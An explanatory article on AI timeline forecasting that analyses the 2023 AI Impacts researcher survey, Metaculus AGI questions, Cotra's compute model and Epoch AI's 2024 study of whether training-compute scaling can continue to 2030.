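# AI forecasting in 2024: the AI Impacts survey, Epoch AI's scaling analysis and shifts in AGI timelines

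## What was being forecast, and where forecasts stood before 2024

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Most interest is in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but forecasters' definitions of it differ enough to change the estimate by decades. These estimates, called timeline forecasts, usually give probabilities by year rather than a single date.

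Four sources of forecasts drew attention in 2024. In January AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, published a survey that 2,778 AI researchers had answered in October 2023. In August the research group Epoch AI examined whether developers could keep enlarging their training runs until 2030. Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and be scored on accuracy, revised their forecasts of when AGI would arrive through the year. Heads of AI companies also publicly named dates for its arrival.

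The survey and Metaculus both collect many people's predictions, without requiring reasons, and combine them into one aggregate forecast (on Metaculus, the "community prediction"). Epoch AI instead modelled physical limits, such as the supply of electricity and chips, to estimate how large a training run could become. Its result is an amount of computation, which can be turned into a date for AGI only with further assumptions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert opinion, the company heads have the best view of the next generation of systems, but also a motive to hype their own work while they raise money.

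The other groups have weaknesses too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the AI Impacts survey, warns that its respondents are experts in AI research but might lack general forecasting skill. Metaculus users have a strong record overall, but Epoch AI called their accuracy on long-range AI questions unclear in an earlier review of timeline forecasts.

### How to read probabilities by year

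The survey's best-known result concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues collected three points from each respondent, for instance the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. They fitted a smooth rising curve (a cumulative gamma distribution) to each person's points and averaged the curves year by year. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives to HLMI by year $t$, the aggregate forecast is

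$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

with $n$ = 1,714 for this question. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The year at which a forecast reaches 50% is its median date.

"AGI in 2047" summarizes that curve poorly. A median date of 2047 means that the forecast puts as much probability after 2047 (or on never) as before it. 2047 need not be the most likely single year, and the summary leaves out the one-in-ten chance by 2027, which is much more urgent than a date two decades away. PYMNTS's headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, includes the word "could" but omits the probabilities.

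Averaging also hides disagreement. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%, which neither of them believes. The real answers varied widely, so 2047 describes the group's average and not a shared expectation. Respondents were also told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Someone who thinks a war or a strict ban is likely could therefore accept the combined forecast and still expect HLMI later.

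Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone tend to have a long tail of late dates. Epoch AI's summary of the Metaculus forecast for general AI on 11 October 2022 gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2025, a median of 2039 and a 90% chance by 2193. The 90% date is more than 150 years after the median, while the 10% date is only 14 years before it. When a forecast is this skewed, the mean date can be decades later than the median, so a report that confuses the two can appear to show a shift that didn't happen.

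### The four definitions

The survey defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ..." Respondents were to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do the work would count even if nobody had bought it. AI Impacts researchers and their co-authors first used the term in 2016, adapting it from an older survey that had set a lower bar, a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

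The survey's other term, full automation of labor (FAOL), refers to the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same exceptions. In all three surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023), the median date for FAOL was more than sixty years after the one for HLMI, even though an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks and the two dates should therefore be close together.

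Neither term comes with a test. HLMI implicitly covers long independent work, since running a project for a year is a task, but its definition gives no way to settle a disagreement about whether HLMI has arrived. Metaculus needs a test because it has to score its users, so each of its questions has resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine whether and when the event has happened.

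The two relevant Metaculus questions are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 18 January 2020, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 23 August 2020. Each requires one system to meet four criteria. The criteria below for weakly general AI come from Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), and those for general AI come from a prediction-market copy of the question, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

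| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Dependably pass a Turing test as demanding as the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% or more on a robust Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences | Average at least 90% on a question set covering many fields by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every field |
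| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one answer per problem |
| Acting | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions |
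| Human yardstick | A typical college-educated person finds all four easy | At least some people can do each |

The wording varies somewhat. The March 2026 copy of the general AI question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* keeps the 90% average but omits the 75% floor.

Both questions require a "unified" system, one that could, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress in the game. Four specialised programs behind one interface would not qualify. A credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria can be enough, without a public demonstration.

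Which criterion is hardest to meet is a matter of opinion. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picks the Turing test for the weakly general question, arguing that it is the only part in which an opponent tries to make the machine fail. 80,000 Hours considers the general question both too strict and too lenient. The robotics criterion makes it too strict, because a system could take over remote jobs or help with scientific research long before it could assemble a model car. But the question doesn't test long independent work or original scientific insight, so a system could meet all the criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

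Superforecasters' answers show how much a forecast depends on the definition of advanced AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) reports that those who answered gave a median date of 2060 for an AI system defined by four tests, which were harder than Metaculus's tests for weakly general AI and easier than its tests for general AI. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be cheap and capable enough to fully substitute for human labor, or that a comparably profound transformation would occur. The follow-up offered no reward for accuracy, and some people answered only one of the two questions, but it is hard to explain so large a gap except by the difference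 in what the questions asked.

### Why computing power counts as evidence

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit the training data. Developers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

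Turning a figure like that into a timeline requires two assumptions. The first is that larger training runs produce more capable models and will continue to. Many forecasts rest on some form of this "scaling hypothesis", according to *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a review of published predictions. The second is that some amount of compute would be enough for the ability in question, and that forecasters can estimate that amount. Under these assumptions, they can predict the year when developers will be able to afford the compute needed.

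In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation would be needed to train it. The low end, about 10^24 FLOP, came from the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. The high end, about 10^52 FLOP, came from all the computation evolution performed in producing the brain. Cotra weighted the possibilities between these extremes, then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast hardware would get cheaper and how much more developers would be willing to spend. The median date was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031.

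A range of 28 orders of magnitude leaves much to judgement, and the forecast also depends on the economic inputs. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's organisers kept Cotra's estimates of the compute needed but used the superforecasters' expectations for some of the other inputs, the median moved to around 2080. Cotra had also cautioned that the model probably gives too high a probability in the first few years, when data or testing could cause delays even if the compute were affordable.

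Some of the tournament's teams argued that scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, might fail, and that AI would then need new breakthroughs. Someone who believes this can accept a projection of training runs in full without changing their forecast of when AGI will arrive, while someone who believes in scaling would count the same projection among the best evidence available.

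### Forecasts from 2016 to 2023

The survey series begins with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which drew on 352 responses collected in May and June 2016 from researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. It gave FAOL a 50% chance within 122 years. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. Asking for the year that matched a given probability produced a different curve from asking for the probability that matched a given year, although the two should have agreed. The researchers had no good reason to prefer either, so they averaged them.

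*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate team's survey of researchers in late 2019, which found a median date of 2060 for machines that can do "every or almost every task" humans can do. The word "almost" makes this a slightly easier target than HLMI. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and the median date for HLMI was also 2060, a change of one year since its survey six years earlier. In the October 2023 survey, little more than a year later, the median moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

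The Metaculus forecast moved earlier and much further. According to 80,000 Hours, it put AGI about 50 years away in 2020, or around 2070. That figure is uncertain because the article calls it a median in one place and a mean in another. ARK Invest's *AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated* (2024), a chart based on Metaculus data, shows a fall from 80 years to 8 by January 2024, but the chart starts in 2019, before the general AI question existed.

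The later values are firmer. In 2023 The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave the forecast date for general AI as October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year earlier. (The 2026 in the headline is the forecast for the weakly general question.) In October 2022, between those two readings, the median was 2039. On these figures, more than half of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so ChatGPT can explain at most part of it.

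Commenters on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) noticed that the general AI date had drifted later through 2021 before it dropped. One fitted a straight line to the forecast's history and extended it to the day when the predicted date would equal the current date, which gave 9 October 2025. The same method gave 31 October 2023 when applied to data from 2022 onward. The Metaculus question was still open after both dates.

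Some of the movement may reflect changes in who was forecasting. In April 2022, a Metaculus AGI date, apparently the one for weakly general AI, moved six years earlier, to 2036. A reader of Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) pointed out that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 within a month. Newcomers with early dates can make the community prediction earlier even if no existing forecaster changes their mind.

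Metaculus users also underestimated how far opinion on their own site would move. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked them to predict the AGI date that the site's best forecasters would give on July 1, 2022. Their median answer was May 2035, with a middle 50% range of May 2031 to October 2040. The date the best forecasters actually gave was June 2030.

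The largest shift on Metaculus came before 2024. Its forecast date for general AI moved more than 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The late 2026 estimate, 15 April 2030, is only a year and a half earlier than the 2023 estimate.

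## The AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers

AI Impacts ran its third survey of AI researchers from 5 to 24 October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The survey's forecasts that made news in 2024 therefore reflected what researchers knew in October 2023. The preprint came out in January 2024 and the journal version in October 2025.

### Who answered, and what they answered

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. In a pilot they offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they paid everyone.

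Each respondent received a random subset of the questions, which left 1,714 usable answers on HLMI, 774 on FAOL and around 250 on each of 39 narrower tasks. For the timing questions, half the respondents, chosen at random, estimated the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities wording). The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within set periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years wording).

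### From three points to 2047

Each answer therefore consists of three points, but the gamma curve that stands in for it has only two adjustable numbers, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$. Such a curve can pass exactly through two points and usually not through a third. The researchers chose the values that made the squared misses as small as possible:

$$\min_{k,\theta}\ \sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j - F(t_j;k,\theta)\bigr)^2$$

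Here $p_j$ is the probability the respondent attached to year $t_j$, and $F$ is the gamma curve. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the same data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that some of these fits are poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when Adamczewski substituted flexible curves that pass through all three points, the aggregate forecast barely changed.

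The averaging method matters more, because some people answered "never", which the survey team recorded as 100 million years. Averaging the years therefore gives a useless result, a mean of about 784,000 years for the 50% date of full automation of labor (FAOL). When probabilities are averaged instead, someone who answers "never" adds zero to every year's total.

The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, but that year is not the median respondent's answer. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities wording put the 50% point for HLMI 20 years away, in 2043. With the fixed-years wording, the median answer reached 50% only at 40 years, in 2063.

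The early part of the aggregate curve is the least representative of typical respondents. For HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10% but the mean was 18%, because a minority gave much higher figures. That minority therefore accounts for much of the aggregate forecast of a 10% chance by 2027.

### What moved, and what didn't

The dates from all three surveys, as Grace and colleagues report them:

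| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less than the 13 years for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was 1.0 year earlier. The expected wait shortened by more than a year, because the surveys were fourteen months apart and a researcher who said "in five years" both times would have moved the date about a year later. A few forecasts moved much further. AI Impacts pointed to full automation of the job of AI researcher, which came forward by about 25 years, and to bestselling fiction, which came forward to about 2030.

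Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the predicted dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks compared. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving also moved two years later, but the 2023 respondents were more confident than those in 2016 that it would arrive by mid-century.

The four venues added since the 2022 survey, which covered only NeurIPS and ICML, don't explain the shift. Within the 2023 sample, respondents from the original two conferences and everyone else differed by about three months on the median date for HLMI and by about six years on FAOL, far less than the overall shifts of 13 and 48 years.

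### The same question, different answers

As in 2016, the two wordings gave very different curves. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities wording and 34 years away (about 2057) in the fixed-years wording. Grace and colleagues again gave both equal weight, so the combined date of 2047 is partly an artefact of that choice.

The shift toward earlier dates since 2022 is better supported than the specific date. Even the question wording that produced longer forecasts gave 34 years, which is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

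The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still, at about 70 years. The researchers say that they cannot account for it, but they offer several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, so the FAOL answers may include the chance of one.
- The FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may make full automation seem further off.
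- Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

Respondents also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own jobs.

Respondents also said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered in that time. Extending those rates in a straight line gives a third estimate, a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before AI as a whole does, but it suggests that the FAOL figure is the outlier.

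Adamczewski pools the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast rather than choosing between them. With medians in place of averages, the pooled forecast puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very little that using medians is. The case for showing the spread of opinion is much stronger, because the middle half of respondents' estimates of the chance of full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski also found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the FAOL date, so most readers saw only the earlier date. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended the reanalysis, and according to Adamczewski the group plans to use the code for later surveys.

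Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *AI Impacts Survey* that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is "a very high bar", because machines must do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than humans. AI could do most office work years before it met that definition, so the survey's 2047 forecast for HLMI is a poor guide to when people would first feel the effects.

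### Is the sample skewed?

Because 85% of the people contacted did not answer, those who did might be unusually interested in the subject. To avoid attracting people with strong views, the invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, but they linked to the earlier surveys, where recipients could find out more. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

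Grace and colleagues also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference they found. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Neither gap seems to matter much, since most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link to the answers. Geography is an exception. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, which would make the aggregate forecast slightly too late.

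These checks cover only traits the researchers could look up, so they can't rule out that people who ignored the email held different opinions for some other reason.

### What respondents said about risk

Respondents also estimated the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity by dividing 100% of the probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. About 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome.

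Each respondent then received one of three questions specifically about extinction. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the last column comes from the journal version.

| Outcome | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run effect | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
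| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The third row is a reason to doubt that these are careful estimates. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the probability in the third row should be no higher than the one in the second. Yet the people who read the narrower description gave higher answers, probably because a vivid cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

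Superforecasters gave a far lower figure than the survey's 5%. In the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the tournament's AI experts gave 3%. Part of the difference from the survey comes from the question, because the survey also counts permanent disempowerment. That can't explain the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament, since both groups answered the same question.

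The wording of the questions might explain more. The tournament's researchers found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI changed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers have more quantitative training, and that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures. The medians on the extinction questions were 9% for those who had thought a lot and 5% for those who had thought little. But people may think more about the risk because they are already worried, so this doesn't show that reflection raises the estimate. The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk.

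About 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 38% chose progress faster than the current speed.

### Task forecasts and later events

Forecasts for the narrower tasks can be checked sooner than those for HLMI. The survey counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to.

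One milestone in the survey is for an AI system to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. According to 80,000 Hours, respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by about 2027 in the 2022 survey and by about 2025 in the 2023 survey. 80,000 Hours judges that models could perhaps already do this in 2023 and definitely could by 2024, so respondents to the 2023 survey were arguably forecasting something that had already happened.

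One task in the survey is to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, from a list of famous ones such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The forecast was 27 years, or 2050, about 20 years later than the forecast for AI writing a bestselling novel. The ban on human help makes this task hard to judge, because a proof that people and a model worked out together would not count.

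The **publishable theorems** milestone requires a system to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". One celebrated proof would not be enough. The forecast was 22 years, or 2045.

The Putnam task is to match the best human entrants in a mathematics competition whose problems are hard but have known solutions. The 2023 survey forecast that this would be feasible by 2033 at the latest. Grace and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2024. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level. A laboratory that can do that could very probably build a system to match the best Putnam entrants within a year, which would meet the survey's definition of "feasible". The forecast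 may therefore have been several years too late. It is still a large improvement on the 2016 survey, whose dates, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, included 2051 for the Putnam and 2066 for publishable theorems.

The Python and Putnam forecasts both seem to have been too late. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* had made a similar complaint about the 2022 survey, in which respondents put several milestones about five years away although ChatGPT reached them within months. The commenter argued that at least one had been reached before the survey came out. AI Impacts had kept old tasks in the questionnaire whether or not it thought AI could already do them, so the late dates are a fault but the inclusion of those tasks isn't. Still, Python and Putnam are only two of the 39 tasks, and both can be done at a keyboard, so they are weak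 evidence about the forecasts for surgery or for wiring a house, which HLMI also requires.

### Later polls of experts

A direct follow-up survey would be the best comparison, but the journal version of October 2025 still has no results later than 2023. Three months earlier, Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, had written in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

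The closest substitute is a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute polls regularly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that panelists gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so when.

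The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

These years look almost identical to the 2023 survey's 2047, but they leave out the one-in-five chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance, the experts' probability by 2050 is about $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$. It reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because they multiply medians from separate answers. The 2026 panel's median date is therefore about a decade later than the 2023 survey's, even though its definition leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people. The panel's question is stricter in requiring that the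 system be on sale and that most panelists recognize it as AGI, but these requirements seem unlikely to offset both the easier target and more than two years of rapid progress. More likely, the two groups have different views.

The panel seems too cautious about the near term. Its experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the poll was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the experts expected by the end of the year had already happened, with more than seven months left.

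The institute had earlier asked the same panel what share of panelists would eventually choose each of several scenarios for AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that the institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. A person who is certain that a scenario will happen may still expect the panel to be split over it. The institute revised its report, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In the 2026 AGI question, the institute does ask for a probability, but of the panel's agreement rather than of AGI itself.

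People who forecast AI as a hobby or a job give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 exercise gave a median of 2030 for machines better than people at every cognitive task. Anyone could join, so the group probably leans towards people who already expected fast progress. Its forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue growth.

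## Epoch AI's analysis of whether scaling could continue to 2030

By 2024 the compute behind the largest AI models had been growing about fourfold a year. Sevilla et al. (2024), in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined whether this growth could physically continue to the end of the decade. They concluded that it probably could. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years of fourfold growth gives

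$$5\times10^{25}\times 4^{6}\approx 2\times10^{29}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. GPT-4 itself took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 in 2019. Epoch AI's analysis, published on 20 August 2024, contains no date for AGI.

The researchers got the figure of 2 × 10^29 by extending a trend, then estimated how large a training run each of four limits would allow in 2030. The ranges below are 80% confidence intervals, and some inputs are the researchers' own guesses.

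| Limit | Supply or constraint in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts (GW) for one company's run | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words, or their equivalent in images and video) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Minimum time for each sequential training step | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

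An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading chip in 2024. The low end of the power range is a tenth of the headline figure, so even though continued scaling is "likely feasible", there is a real chance that the trend breaks before 2030.

### Power

Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 once servers, networking and cooling are included, which makes 27 megawatts (MW) for the whole cluster. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but the researchers expected its power demand to grow much less:

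- Chips had been doing about 1.28 times as much arithmetic per watt each year, which makes a factor of 4 by 2030.
- Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double the efficiency.
- Runs would last three times as long. This lowers the power a run draws at any moment, though not the total energy it uses.

Together these give a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, so the power needed is

$$\frac{5{,}000}{24}\times 27\ \text{MW}\approx 5.6\ \text{GW}$$

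or roughly 6 GW. For comparison, a large aluminum smelter draws up to about 1 GW, and all US data centers together drew about 20 GW on average in 2024.

To estimate the supply, Epoch AI assumed that US data center capacity would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Websites, cloud storage and other uses unrelated to AI would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might control 33% of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one training run. That run could then use about 8 GW, or 26% of the AI capacity.

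The largest training run would have about 8 GW available, only 2 GW more than it needs. The 30 GW available for AI as a whole is the difference between two larger forecasts, so a small error in either changes it a lot. Epoch AI assumed that non-AI demand would grow 8% a year, the low end of existing forecasts. At 11%, the high end, only about 21 GW would remain for AI and 5.5 GW for the largest run, slightly less than it needs.

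A single campus could probably supply 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Even at 5 GW, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take more than 300 days, so a company might prefer to spread the work over several sites. This is possible because the sites need to exchange results only once per batch of training data. Even on an 11,000 km fiber loop around the United States, the signal delay would be about 110 milliseconds per exchange, which allows about 240 million exchanges in 300 days. The links would need far more bandwidth than one current switch provides, but adding fiber and switches would cost little compared with the chips.

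A company could also pay for new power plants. The researchers estimated that by 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips it runs, and developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and new plants had recently been waiting an average of five years for a grid connection.

### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Sixteen million would finish it in six months if each had a peak rate of 2 × 10^15 operations per second and ran at 40% of that peak. If one company can obtain about a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must be about 100 million H100-equivalents for the run to be possible.

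The median projection for 2030 was well above the 20 million H100-equivalents that the trend requires one company to have. After subtracting rivals' chips and those serving users, Epoch AI expected about 100 million H100-equivalents to be available for a single company's training run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The report therefore uses the figure of 100 million in two different senses.

The main constraints on chip production were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Making the processors was less of a constraint, since the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. The researchers expected chip output to grow between 30% and 100% a year.

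### Data

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after the removal of duplicates, more than 30 times the largest known training dataset of 2024. A common rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, recommends 20 training tokens for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With 500 trillion tokens, that means 25 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

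$$6\times(25\times10^{12})\times(500\times10^{12})=7.5\times10^{28}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about 8 × 10^28, less than half of what the trend requires by 2030. The gap is smaller than it looks, because under this rule compute rises with the square of the data. If the web's text grows by half by 2030, as the researchers expected, the limit rises to about 1.7 × 10^29.

Images and video could supply the rest. Epoch AI estimated that there are roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these would add more than 400 trillion tokens. But 22 is a guess from a range of 2 to 290, and at 2 tokens the total would be only 40 trillion. It is also unclear how much images and video help a model to reason. These uncertainties explain why the data range in the table spans more than three orders of magnitude.

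The estimate leaves out synthetic data, which is text that AI models generate for training other models. Generating enough of it might roughly double the compute a training run needs. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. As of August 2024, no one had shown that it could replace human text at the largest scale.

### The latency wall

However many chips it uses, a training run takes a minimum amount of time, called the latency wall. Chips can process all the examples in a batch at the same time, but each batch can't start until the previous one is finished, and the calculation for each batch must pass through the model's layers one after another.

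In one of Epoch AI's latency calculations, each layer takes at least 120 microseconds to process a batch of 60 million tokens. A model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers and train on 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, or about 233 million batches. Multiplying the time per layer by the number of layers and the number of batches gives about 25 million seconds, or a little over nine months, the longest run the researchers considered practical. Such a run would use 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Another calculation included the delay from communication between servers, which lowered the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP, still 35 times the 2030 figure. Latency would therefore not limit training until the 2030s, and the researchers expected power to run short first, then chips.

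### What the analysis leaves open

The chips for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost around $200 billion, or half that if the run took six months instead of three. Sevilla et al. thought it plausible that companies would spend this much, because the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, and AI that replaced even part of that labor would be worth trillions. However, their report doesn't include a thorough study of investment.

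Epoch AI also wrote little about how much more capable the added compute would make models. It suggested that the step from GPT-4 to a 2030 model might be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but this was an analogy, and news reports had put it in doubt within three months.

### The dispute over diminishing returns

In November 2024, news outlets reported that leading companies were no longer getting the improvements they expected from larger pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a prominent advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

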